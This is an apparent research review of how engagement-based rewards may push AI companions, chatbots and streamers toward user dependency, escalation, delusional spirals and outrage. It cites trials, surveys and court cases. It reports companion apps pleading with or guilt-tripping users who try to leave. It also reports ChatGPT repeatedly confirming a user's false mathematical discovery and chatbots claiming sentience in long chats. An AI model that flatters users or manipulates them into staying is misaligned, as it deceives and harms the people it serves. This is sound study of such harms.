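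People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, and socialised less with other people, than those who spent less, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial levels. They also scored higher on emotional dependence, which mostly measured distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot, and on problematic use, which is closer to dependency as defined above. These are correlations, because the researchers didn't assign how much time anyone spent. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonely and talk to ChatGPT more.

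The correlation also covers a narrow range of use. The average person used ChatGPT for a little over five minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, which would be light use for an evening on a companion app. Citing earlier work, Nguyen and colleagues note that emotional conversations are uncommon in ordinary use and concentrated among a small number of people. An average over 981 volunteers can easily miss those people.

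Participants randomly assigned to the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes of use a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. Yet for the same amount of time, the voice group scored lower on dependence and problematic use. So a design that increases engagement needn't make each minute more habit-forming. But because the researchers held time constant, the comparison leaves out any dependence that came from the extra minutes the voice added. The advantage of voice also shrank or disappeared among heavy users.

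Loneliness and socialising with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial. Every group had a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT or the time of year caused either change.

#### Wanting more and liking less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that varied the chatbot's behaviour much more precisely. The trial studied the difference between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the urge to have it again). The two normally go together, but in an addiction a person can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less.

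The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to make it seek a relationship with the user. At a strength of +1, the chatbot joked, disclosed things about "itself" and claimed to have feelings. At −1, it was cold and formal. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five strengths and had them talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

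In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, partly because people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and partly because they grew to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. Sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month, and it rose faster with the relationship-seeking versions. People who had those versions also became about 6 points more interested in finding AI companionship in the future. Yet their emotional and social health afterward was no better than that of people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding versions.

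Kirk and colleagues grouped people by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting had risen while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 given a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate is one more for every 11 when comparing personal conversations with a relationship-seeking AI to impersonal conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

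One in 23 is a difference of about four percentage points, so most people who showed the pattern would have shown it with the cold chatbot too. Some may have shown it only because their ratings were noisy. The measure of wanting also has a problem, because sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People can be sad about the end of almost anything they have done daily for a month. The trial did not require anyone to show that they couldn't stop or that they had given something up. It therefore shows that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment and a wish for more, with no measured benefit, but it does not show dependency.

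The most important result for training is that ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, attachment, and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate steering strength, around +0.5. A developer who tuned the chatbot only to be engaging would therefore have unintentionally chosen roughly the setting that made people most attached. A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations would also have overestimated how much people would like that setting a month later. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.28 on the same scale, and models had been getting more relationship-seeking since 2023.

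#### Evidence against a special pull

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), however, summarises an experiment in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. In a follow-up four weeks later, the word games proved more habit-forming. Any daily routine can create a habit, so without such a control group, researchers may mistake the effect of the routine for an effect of the companion. The result doesn't rule out dependency in people who seek out a companion, because these participants were randomly assigned theirs.

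*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, December 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with them, but conclude that the studies establish neither true psychological attachment nor a distinct behavioural addiction. This is consistent with the trials above, which found some elements of dependency in some people but never full dependency.

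### Loneliness, and who seeks out a companion

The findings seem to conflict most on loneliness. Moen's *do ai companions make loneliness worse?* (2026), a summary published by a wellness app, reports that in short experiments, a session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues assigned nearly 300 first-semester students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a very supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely than the journal group.

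These results are compatible, because a chat can lift someone's mood for an evening without changing how many friends they have two weeks later. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that the relationship-seeking chatbot improved people's mood more right after a conversation, but that this benefit shrank over the month.

Surveys of people who already use companions tend to show worse results than the experiments, and the simplest explanation is that lonely people seek companions out. In a hypothetical group of 200 people, 100 score 7 out of 10 for loneliness and 100 score 3. Half of the lonelier people and a tenth of the others get a companion, which lowers each user's score by one point. Users then average 5.3 and non-users 4.4, so a survey would find that users are lonelier even though the companion made each of them less lonely.

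Following the same people over time is a partial remedy. Moen describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in which lonelier people turned to social chatbots more, and greater use also predicted more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports two surveys of Character.AI users, about a year apart. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and the link was statistically mediated by less contact with people, the displacement half of the definition. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey. With only two surveys, it is also hard to tell whether chatbot use reduced people's contact with friends or reduced contact led them to the chatbot.

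Of the 439 people who came back to the same survey, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether within a year. The survey does not show how hard they found it to quit.

An August 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* adds that what people say to a companion may matter. SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) reports that the users who confided most in their companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. This is again a correlation, and people with the most troubles are likely to confide the most.

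The clearest evidence that AI use can displace human contact comes from people who mostly weren't using AI for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. Those who gave them up for 14 days became somewhat less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they resumed using AI. Some said they had asked other people for help with things they would normally have given to the AI.

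Because the researchers assigned who stopped, this is good evidence that using the assistant caused the harm, but the harm is small and is not dependency. For 84% of these people the most common use was getting work done, and a tool can replace a chat with a colleague without being hard to stop using. The result does support the less sinister route, since a reward that only made an assistant more useful could still leave its users a little more alone.

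### Accounts of trying to leave

Trials and surveys mostly report averages, and the people who can't stop using these AIs may be a small minority. Their own accounts are the best evidence about them.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. The companions asked constant follow-up questions and often appealed for care. When one student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. When another participant visited her boyfriend, the app sent notifications asking why she was with someone else. A woman who was about to delete her app after her exams recalled that the farewell conversation made her doubt the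 decision.

One man wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but kept going back because the characters moved and spoke so convincingly, which fits the "hard to stop" half of dependency. The researchers recruited through online forums and approached people who had already posted about their AI relationships, so the study can't show how common this is. It does show that companions behave this way in long relationships as well as after four test messages, and that some users find it hard to leave.

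Teenagers describe similar problems. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be written by 13- to 17-year-olds. The posters valued companions for comfort and for practising difficult conversations. Some also wrote about neglecting schoolwork and replacing friends with the chatbot. Some felt guilt or grief over the AI even though they knew it was artificial.

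This evidence comes closest to meeting the full definition because it covers both the difficulty of stopping and what people lost. It still can't show how common dependency is. The study searched almost 900,000 posts for words connected with attachment, distress and overuse, which is partly why it found troubled users. Teenagers who enjoy a short chat and then get on with their day are unlikely to post about it. The posts also aren't enough to separate the app's effects from the poster's other problems.

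### Inferring what a companion is rewarded for

If companies won't say what they reward, researchers might try to infer it from how the chatbots behave. Chu, Wu and colleagues attempted something like this in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (June 2026), with about 47,000 turns of conversation from Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

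They sorted each user message into one of five states, such as distress or asking for help, and each chatbot reply into one of seven types, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement with a belief. They assumed that the chatbot chooses reply type a in state s with a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of that choice. They then searched for the rewards that best reproduce the conversations.

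When users were distressed, Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, and Character.AI had no dominant response, perhaps because its data mixed many characters written by different users. A reward for continued chatting would favour Replika's questions, since a question invites an answer. But good listeners ask questions too, so the pattern doesn't show whether a companion has learned to help or to prolong the chat. The Replika results also come from only 47 conversations, a few of them extremely long.

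GPT-4.1 was the only one of the three with data from the same users over several weeks, and its behaviour moved in the other direction. In conversations about inner distress, the share of replies that asked a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week over four weeks. More of its replies set limits or referred the user elsewhere. Chu and colleagues worry that the model was withdrawing from people who needed it. These changes aren't what one would expect from a model that had learned above all to keep people talking.

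The inferred reward is also different from the training reward, as Chu and colleagues acknowledge. It summarises how the finished product behaves, including the effects of its instructions and safety filters. If one company trained its model on session length and another instructed its model to be curious, both models could show the same pattern of questions, and the method would infer the same "reward" for each. The study therefore shows only behaviour, and Chu and colleagues do not claim that the behaviour caused dependency.

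### Other sources of clinging replies

Companies rarely disclose their training rewards, so a clinging reply has several possible explanations. One is role-play data. Chai's developers trained their model further on novels, where lovers often beg each other not to go. A model that has learned to continue such scenes can produce a plea without ever having been rewarded for engagement. Users can also supply the fictional setting. In Chen and Hiniker's study, the most alarming companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end the relationship. Another user had written that character, basing it on a figure from a book who had a mental illness.

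Instructions can have the same effect. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion called Day and had 22 adults chat with it for a month. Its prompts contained conversational goals that the participants didn't know about, such as getting someone to say more about a feeling. When Day kept returning to a subject, some participants felt pushed. This persistence came from written instructions, and a company that wanted longer sessions could quickly write similar ones.

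Vecchione and colleagues describe general-purpose chatbots as optimised for engagement, and many writers on companion apps assume the same. They may be right, and companies certainly have a commercial motive. But interviews with users can't show what a company rewarded in training, and a company that wants to keep people chatting could just as well add an instruction to the model's prompt.

A company could cheaply answer part of the question by sending the same thousand goodbyes to its model before and after reward training and counting the replies that try to keep the user from leaving. Meta's researchers did a similar count of replies containing "bye", but Chai's published experiments include no such count. To learn whether the replies also made anyone dependent, the company would have to randomly assign users to the two versions, follow them for months, and ask how they were sleeping,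 who they had spent time with, and whether they had tried to stop using the model.

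## Escalation

Escalation occurs when a performer must do more intense, risky or costly things over time to get the same response. For example, a streamer who once excited the chat by eating one hot pepper may now need to eat three to get the same reaction.

Escalation is different from dependence and from novelty. A person can depend on something that never intensifies, such as the same gentle story from a companion app, which they may need every night for years to fall asleep. A person can also want escalation without being dependent, like a horror fan who wants each film to be nastier than the last but can go without horror films all summer. A streamer who plays a new game every week is offering something different rather than something stronger. If a different act of the same strength brings back the audience's reaction, the audience was bored with the repetition, but if only a stronger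 act does, the show is escalating.

### A small model of habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening. Suppose that an audience reacts only to the part of a show that exceeds what it is used to, and that after each show its habit moves halfway to the latest intensity:

response = intensity − habit

new habit = old habit + ½ × (intensity − old habit)

A performer who wants a response of 1 every time has to stay 1 above the habit. The habit then rises by 0.5 after each show, so each show must be 0.5 stronger than the last.

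| Show | Habit, if the performer keeps up | Intensity needed for a response of 1 | Response if every show stays at intensity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.125 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.001 |

The intensity climbs forever because the audience never forgets and the response depends only on the gap. Moving halfway rather than some other fraction affects only the speed of the climb, so a habit that moved a tenth of the way would still push the intensity up by 0.1 per show.

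The intensity needed levels off at 3 if a fifth of the habit fades before the next show, and at 1.5 if half of it fades. Escalation is therefore more limited for a weekly show than for a stream that runs day and night, which leaves habit little time to fade. Intensity also stops rising if people keep some of their enjoyment of familiar things. If an audience subtracts only 80% of its habit, a show that stays at intensity 5 will keep getting a response of 1.

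Viewers can also leave. Take 100 people whose limits are spread evenly from 0 to 10, each of whom quits once the intensity passes their limit. By the eleventh show, at intensity 6, only 40 remain. The total response has dropped from 90 to 40, but the average per remaining viewer is still 1. A system rewarded for the total would have a reason to stop, and one rewarded for the average would not. Donations might not fall either, if the few people who pay most are also the hardest to shock. (Newcomers complicate this. They have no habit yet, so a show at intensity 6 hits them six times as hard as it hits the regulars, which may thrill them or drive them straight out.)

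Gradual escalation is the best policy in this model only if intensity carries a penalty. With a ceiling of 10, a performer who opens at 10 and stays there gets responses of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, nearly 20 in all, while one who climbs slowly gets 19 over nineteen shows. A learner that discounts later rewards would start at the top. The slow climb suits performers who need a steady income or who risk injuries or bans from extreme acts.

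### Paid stunts and marathon streams

On some human streams, viewers can pay for a specific act. The extreme version is trash streaming, in which streamers do degrading or violent things to themselves or others. *The death of a French streamer sheds light on the depths* (Miansoni, 2025) traces the genre to the 2010s and its popularity to Russia and Poland. It quotes the researchers Barbara Cyrek and Malwina Popiołek, who argued in 2022 that more tools for influencing a broadcast mean more chances for extreme content. Russia banned trash streams after a man beat his pregnant girlfriend and locked her outside in her underwear during a live stream, and she died.

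The best-documented recent case is that of Raphaël Graven, a 46-year-old Frenchman known online as Jean Pormanove. He died in his sleep on 18 August 2025, during a broadcast of more than 298 hours on Kick, an Australian platform with looser moderation than Twitch. Two younger co-streamers, Owen Cenazandotti and Safine Hamadi, had hit and insulted him during the broadcast. At the end, the donation counter showed more than €36,000, or about €120 an hour.

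Accounts differ on what viewers were paying for. According to Ara, they named what they wanted done to Graven in exchange for donations. AP's *French streamer's on-air death provokes outcry as authorities probe allegations of abuse* gives a weaker version, from the investigative site Mediapart, in which payments sometimes encouraged the abuse. *Death of live streamer on kick.com* (Blocman, 2026) summarises a Paris court's ruling of December 2025, which found that the channel encouraged the audience to pay to continue watching. Viewers who pay for a particular blow choose the stunt, while those who pay to keep the show running leave that choice to the streamers and reward them for whatever holds attention.

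The streamers described their motive much as their critics did. Graven and another man who appeared to be a victim told investigators they had staged the events to "generate a buzz" and make money. Hamadi, quoted by PhilSTAR Life, said the group wanted spectacular scenes so that people would clip the videos and talk about them. He also said that Cenazandotti, who ran the channel, paid him and Graven €6,000 a month each. If so, Graven took the blows for a flat wage, and it was mainly Cenazandotti who had an incentive to make the next scene bigger. Prosecutors put Graven's net earnings from the streams at about €265,000 between 2021 and 2025, according to CP24's *French men get suspended jail sentences over livestreamed death* (2026).

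On 5 August 2026 a court in Nice convicted both men of violence and incitement to hatred. Hamadi received an 18-month suspended sentence and Cenazandotti a two-year one, along with fines. The court did not hold them responsible for the death, which prosecutors attributed to Graven's poor health and fragile heart. Reports conflict on whether the court also convicted them of exploiting a vulnerable man. Il Post's *Due persone sono state condannate per le violenze che portarono alla morte* (2026) reports that it did, while Hamadi's lawyer told Reuters that the court had acquitted them of that charge because Graven had told police he consented. The summary of the prosecutor's statement in MLex's *French court hands down convictions in Kick livestreamer's death* (2026) mentions only violence and incitement, which fits the lawyer's account.

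Kick's role is still unresolved. In January 2026 the Paris prosecutor's office opened a judicial investigation of the company and its managers for offences including failure to assist a person in danger (Parquet de Paris, 2026). Investigators are also examining whether Kick paid the two co-streamers, which would mean their money came from the platform as well as the audience.

All this shows that people paid for a violent show and that its makers put it on for the money. It is much weaker evidence of escalation, which requires the violence to have increased over time. CTV News' *French streamers held over death in live broadcast* reports that by December 2024, eight months before the death, prosecutors had already found footage of Graven being struck and shot with paintball guns. The violence may still have been increasing then, or it may have reached that level long before and stayed there.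 Determining which would require a dated record of the stunts and the takings, which the court reports and news accounts don't provide.

The case is also unusual. The Paris court found that the channel made up "far less than 1%" of Kick's French-language content, and that the government had not proved a harmful model across the platform. Many streamers accept donations without hitting anyone. The reward and the audience's requests contributed to the violence here, but it also required performers who were willing to go along and a platform that allowed it.

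### Audience capture

Audience capture is a slower process in which a performer becomes what the audience rewards, without anyone having to order a stunt. The writer Gurwinder Bhogal popularised the idea in a 2022 essay, *The Perils of Audience Capture*, whose main example is Nicholas Perry, the YouTuber known as Nikocado Avocado. Perry began as a vegan who played the violin. He found a large audience by eating enormous meals on camera, and over the years his meals and tantrums became more extreme and he gained weight.

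Perry's case seems to fit the habituation model, but later events complicate that reading. In September 2024 he revealed that he had lost about 250 pounds off camera while spending roughly two years posting prerecorded videos, which his audience kept watching. He presented this as a deliberate performance. He may have been flattering himself, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a performer is being shaped by his audience or acting deliberately, and a few famous cases can't show how often either occurs.

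A language model trained on donations would have no private self to recover. It would also feel none of the pain, illness or shame that slows a human down. In the model above, these were the reasons to escalate gradually. Only the developer, the platform and the loss of viewers would restrain an AI character. This is an inference from how human streamers behave, and no experiment has yet tested it on an AI streamer.

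### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

The longest-running argument about escalation concerns YouTube's recommendations. Critics reasoned that viewers tire of mild political videos, so a system rewarded for watch time would learn to recommend steadily stronger ones. To test this, researchers have to separate what the system recommends from what viewers were already looking for.

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 330,000 videos on 349 channels and tracked the people who commented on them. Many people who commented on white-nationalist channels had earlier commented on milder contrarian ones, but the comments don't show what caused this migration. The recommendations the researchers collected weren't personalised, and they led to the most extreme channels only through YouTube's suggestions of channels, not videos.

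In *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues studied the browsing histories of over 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019. They found no sign that viewing got more extreme during a session, as it should if a recommender built to maximize watch time were responding to bored viewers. People who watched far-right videos often came to them from elsewhere on the web, where they read similar material. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues reached a compatible result with 1,181 Americans in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (2023). Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment and mostly subscribed to the channels. YouTube rarely recommended such videos to non-subscribers.

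The best evidence on the other side is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), in which Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues built 100,000 automated accounts, gave each a political viewing history and had it follow YouTube's recommendations. The share of recommendations from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels grew as accounts followed more recommendations, most of all for those with a very right-wing history. That share stayed small, at no more than about 2.5%, although over a third of the accounts received at least one such recommendation.

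Those accounts clicked whatever came next, which real people don't do. Hosseinmardi and a partly different team addressed this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) by having bots first copy a real person's viewing history. One bot then kept copying the person's actual choices, while others followed the recommender. The bots that followed the recommender watched less partisan content than the one that copied the person, and the difference was largest for the heaviest consumers of partisan videos. If the reward had been pushing people toward extremes, the bots that followed the recommender should have watched the most partisan content.

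These findings are more compatible than the public argument suggests. A recommender can have a moderating effect on the average partisan viewer and still occasionally recommend a conspiracy channel to someone who will like it. Most of the data also come from after January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" material, so they can't rule out that the 2016 system led viewers toward more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' browsing records do go back that far, but they show only what people watched, not what YouTube recommended.

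Whether more extreme recommendations change people's opinions is a separate question. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues ran experiments with nearly 9,000 people on their own YouTube-like site. Some participants got recommendations that leaned heavily one way or grew more extreme, and their opinions barely changed. The sessions were short, so the experiments don't rule out slower effects.

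For American political videos since 2019, viewers mostly sought out the extreme material themselves, and the reward did little to push them toward it. One reason may be that the habituation model fits politics poorly. A conservative who tires of tax policy can switch to football, and a recommender rewarded for watch time earns as much from a minute of either.

### Delusional spirals in long chats

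A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a chatbot keeps affirming a false belief and the belief keeps growing. The best-known case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter whose chat history Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman examined for The New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Brooks asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next 21 days and about 300 hours, he came to believe that they had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He had no history of mental illness, and he asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real. ChatGPT assured him that it was. He stopped believing it after he asked Google's Gemini, which had no part in the earlier conversation and told him the discovery was very unlikely to be real.

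Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran automatic classifiers over a sample of 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. More than 85% showed unwavering agreement, and over 90% affirmed that Brooks was special. Agreement this frequent could hardly increase, but the claims ChatGPT agreed with escalated from a remark about pi to a threat to the world's banks.

So a spiral doesn't require habituation. Suppose a man gives his theory a 10% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 9, and assumes the chatbot is twice as likely to say "yes" if the theory is true as if it is false. Each yes then doubles the odds. After five of them the odds are 32 to 9, or 78%, and after ten he is 99% sure. He calculates correctly, but his assumption about the chatbot is wrong. It agrees with everything, so its answers give him no evidence, and the odds should have stayed at 1 to 9.

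A warning label may not prevent delusional spiralling. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a perfectly rational user talking to a chatbot that favours what the user already believes. Some simulated users spiralled even when they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Some also spiralled when the chatbot could say only true things, since it could still choose which true things to mention. These simulations show that sycophancy is enough to cause a spiral in principle, but they don't measure how often it does so in people.

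*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Signs of delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Long chats may weaken a model's safeguards, or such declarations may keep people chatting, and the researchers leave both possibilities open. Since the study included only 19 people, selected because they reported harm, the logs can't show how common these patterns are among chatbot users in general.

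Some independent evidence supports the first reading. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people and found that several models agreed with a user more when they had that user's history in context. The weights were the same in both cases. A chat can therefore escalate without any training, because the model is continuing a text in which it has already agreed many times.

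A script makes it easier to isolate the user's share of the escalation. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues gave eight language models the same 16 conversations, each of 12 turns, in which a simulated user moves from odd hints toward a full delusion and sometimes a dangerous plan. The user, who stands in for the audience here, escalated whatever the model replied. All the models confirmed delusions, some much more than others, and they offered a safety intervention in only about a third of the turns that called for one. They did worse when the delusion was implicit.

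If reward made the models so agreeable, it did so during earlier training. The thumbs reward in OpenAI's April 2025 update can't be the full explanation, because Brooks's conversation took place in May, after the company had withdrawn that update. Rewards based on raters' choices may also have favoured agreement long before. The most likely explanation is that the user makes growing claims, approval-based training inclines the model to agree, and the length of the chat adds to the escalation. The effect of training is the only part of this explanation that involves reward, and these studies offer the least direct evidence for it because none of them compares the same model with and without that reward.

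## Outrage and false claims

Outrage is anger at a perceived moral wrong, which a performer can express or provoke. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) counts a post as outrage if the writer is reacting to a breach of their own moral rules, feels something like anger, disgust or contempt, and blames someone or wants them punished. A viewer who swears when an AI streamer loses an easy game is angry, but one who thinks the streamer cheated may be outraged. Many platform studies instead measure toxicity, meaning rudeness or hostility, which often has no moral content.

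False claims are a separate problem from outrage, since a sentence's tone doesn't determine whether it is true. But audience signals have the same weakness with both, because they record that people reacted, and people can react to a claim without checking it.

### Which signals reward outrage?

Chat volume counts a furious message the same as a kind one, and a provocative remark gives people on both sides a reason to type. Outrage also does well on sharing. Leach, Formanowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Outrage Predicts the Virality of Petitions for Change on Social Media*, studied 1.29 million posts on X (formerly Twitter) that linked to 24,785 petitions. For each standard deviation of extra outrage in the posts about a petition, they got about 7% more likes and 10% more reposts. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much something typically varies.)

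The petitions did not get more signatures, however. Petitions tended to get more signatures when they used language about taking action, about "we" and "us", and about kindness, but this language had little relation to likes and reposts. These are correlations, and people may write angrily about causes that would have attracted few signatures anyway. Still, signing a petition takes more effort than pressing a like button, and in that respect it is closer to a donation than to a chat message.

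The best evidence on watch time comes from an experiment on hostility in general. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, had 742 people install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group. The hidden text made up about 7% of the posts, comments and replies they would otherwise have seen. Those people spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9%. The effect on engagement was weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube, which most resembles a live stream. But the extension could hide only text, so on YouTube it removed hostile comments and left hostile videos in place.

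In a follow-up survey of 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. People also seemed to want more money to read further hateful posts, which suggests that hate caught their attention without benefiting them. Posts that merely contained swearing didn't have this effect, and people found them more entertaining than milder versions. An AI character that swears may therefore be harmless fun in a way that a hateful one isn't.

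Of the audience reward signals, donations give streamers the least clear incentive to be angry. Xi, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied 1,810 hours of Chinese entertainment streams in *The impact of streamer emotions on viewer gifting behavior* and found that viewers sent more gifts when the streamer looked happy or surprised, and sometimes when the streamer looked sad. QUT (2026), an Australian university, reports that influencers who often switched emotions during live sales sessions got more likes and comments but sold less.

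Some paying audiences do want anger, as the far-right streamers and their "mega-donors" show. *Virtual Stars, Real Fans* (2025) also finds that paying members of VTubers' channels send more toxic messages than other viewers, and more than they did before they started paying. But the paper counts sexual messages as toxic, and some of the "violent" messages are flirtatious requests for the VTuber to step on the sender.

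Training a model on chat volume or shares therefore rewards outrage most clearly. With donations, the effect depends heavily on who is donating.

### Likes teach people to express outrage

Likes and shares already reward people on Twitter for expressing outrage. To find out whether people learn from these rewards, Brady and colleagues collected the tweet histories of 7,331 users, a total of 12.7 million tweets. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The others, who were less political on average, had tweeted about a passenger forcibly removed from an overbooked United Airlines plane. The researchers trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets to detect outrage.

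If a user got twice the usual likes and shares for outrage on one day, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage from them on their next day of tweeting. At that rate, someone who normally writes one outraged tweet a day would write an extra one every five to seven weeks, assuming the additional likes and shares kept coming. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

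The researchers adjusted for how often people tweeted, how many followers they had, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and the likes they got for other tweets. They also checked that big news days didn't explain the result. The pattern was fairly specific to outrage, since likes for negative tweets in general predicted a smaller increase among the political users and no increase among the others.

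This still can't prove that the likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged political tweet and a neutral one, with the task of collecting as many likes as possible. When outraged tweets earned more likes, people gradually chose them more often. In the second experiment, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose those.

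People can learn from likes to express calm as well as outrage. The experiments don't show that likes make anyone angrier, because the participants were deliberately trying to earn points, and the researchers measured what participants posted rather than what they felt.

Participants who had just scrolled through a mostly outraged feed tended to choose an outraged tweet on their first turn, before they had received any likes. On Twitter itself, users surrounded by more ideologically extreme accounts also expressed more outrage, and likes affected them less. An AI streamer with an angry chat is in a similar position because it continues the text in front of it before it receives any reward.

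Many platforms also make it easier to count approval than disapproval. *Social media feedback and extreme opinion expression* (Konovalova, Le Mens and Schöll, 2023) simulated people who learn from feedback, and found that they generally expressed more extreme opinions when they couldn't see how many people had reacted negatively. Suppose one remark pleases 60 viewers and disgusts 40, while another pleases 50 and bothers nobody. The first remark wins by 60 to 50 if only likes count, but loses by 20 to 50 if dislikes are subtracted. Donations have this problem too, because viewers can't subtract money to show disapproval.

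### Twitter's ranking algorithm

Brady and colleagues studied people who learned from likes. A ranking algorithm can also favour outrage by learning which posts get a response and showing more of them. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet, retweet it or linger on it for at least two minutes.

That February, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, had collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users. One set was the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the other was the ten newest from accounts they followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The table gives the difference the algorithm made, in standard deviations.

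| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make the average tweet picked by the algorithm angrier than about 68% of the newest ones. The algorithm's picks were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents (+0.24). They left readers feeling worse about those opponents and slightly better about their own side.

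The ratings suggest that engagement may not reveal what people want. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, yet users said they wanted its political picks less than the newest political tweets. The difference is small, though, and users slightly preferred the algorithm's picks overall. Ranking by what users say they want is one possible remedy, but it has its own problems.

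Twitter's algorithm made readers feel more of every emotion the survey asked about, including happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that Twitter kept the versions of the algorithm that brought people back. The algorithm seems to have favoured strong feelings in general, and anger was the main one in political tweets.

This audit improves on counting likes on angry posts because it compares the algorithm's picks with tweets from accounts people had chosen to follow. But the algorithm also influences whom people follow, so the comparison may understate its effect. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. The audit also covered ten tweets at one moment, so it can't show whether anyone's views changed for long. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment on Facebook's and Instagram's ranking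 that found no significant effect on how people felt about the two political sides, even after three months.

### Facebook's angry reactions

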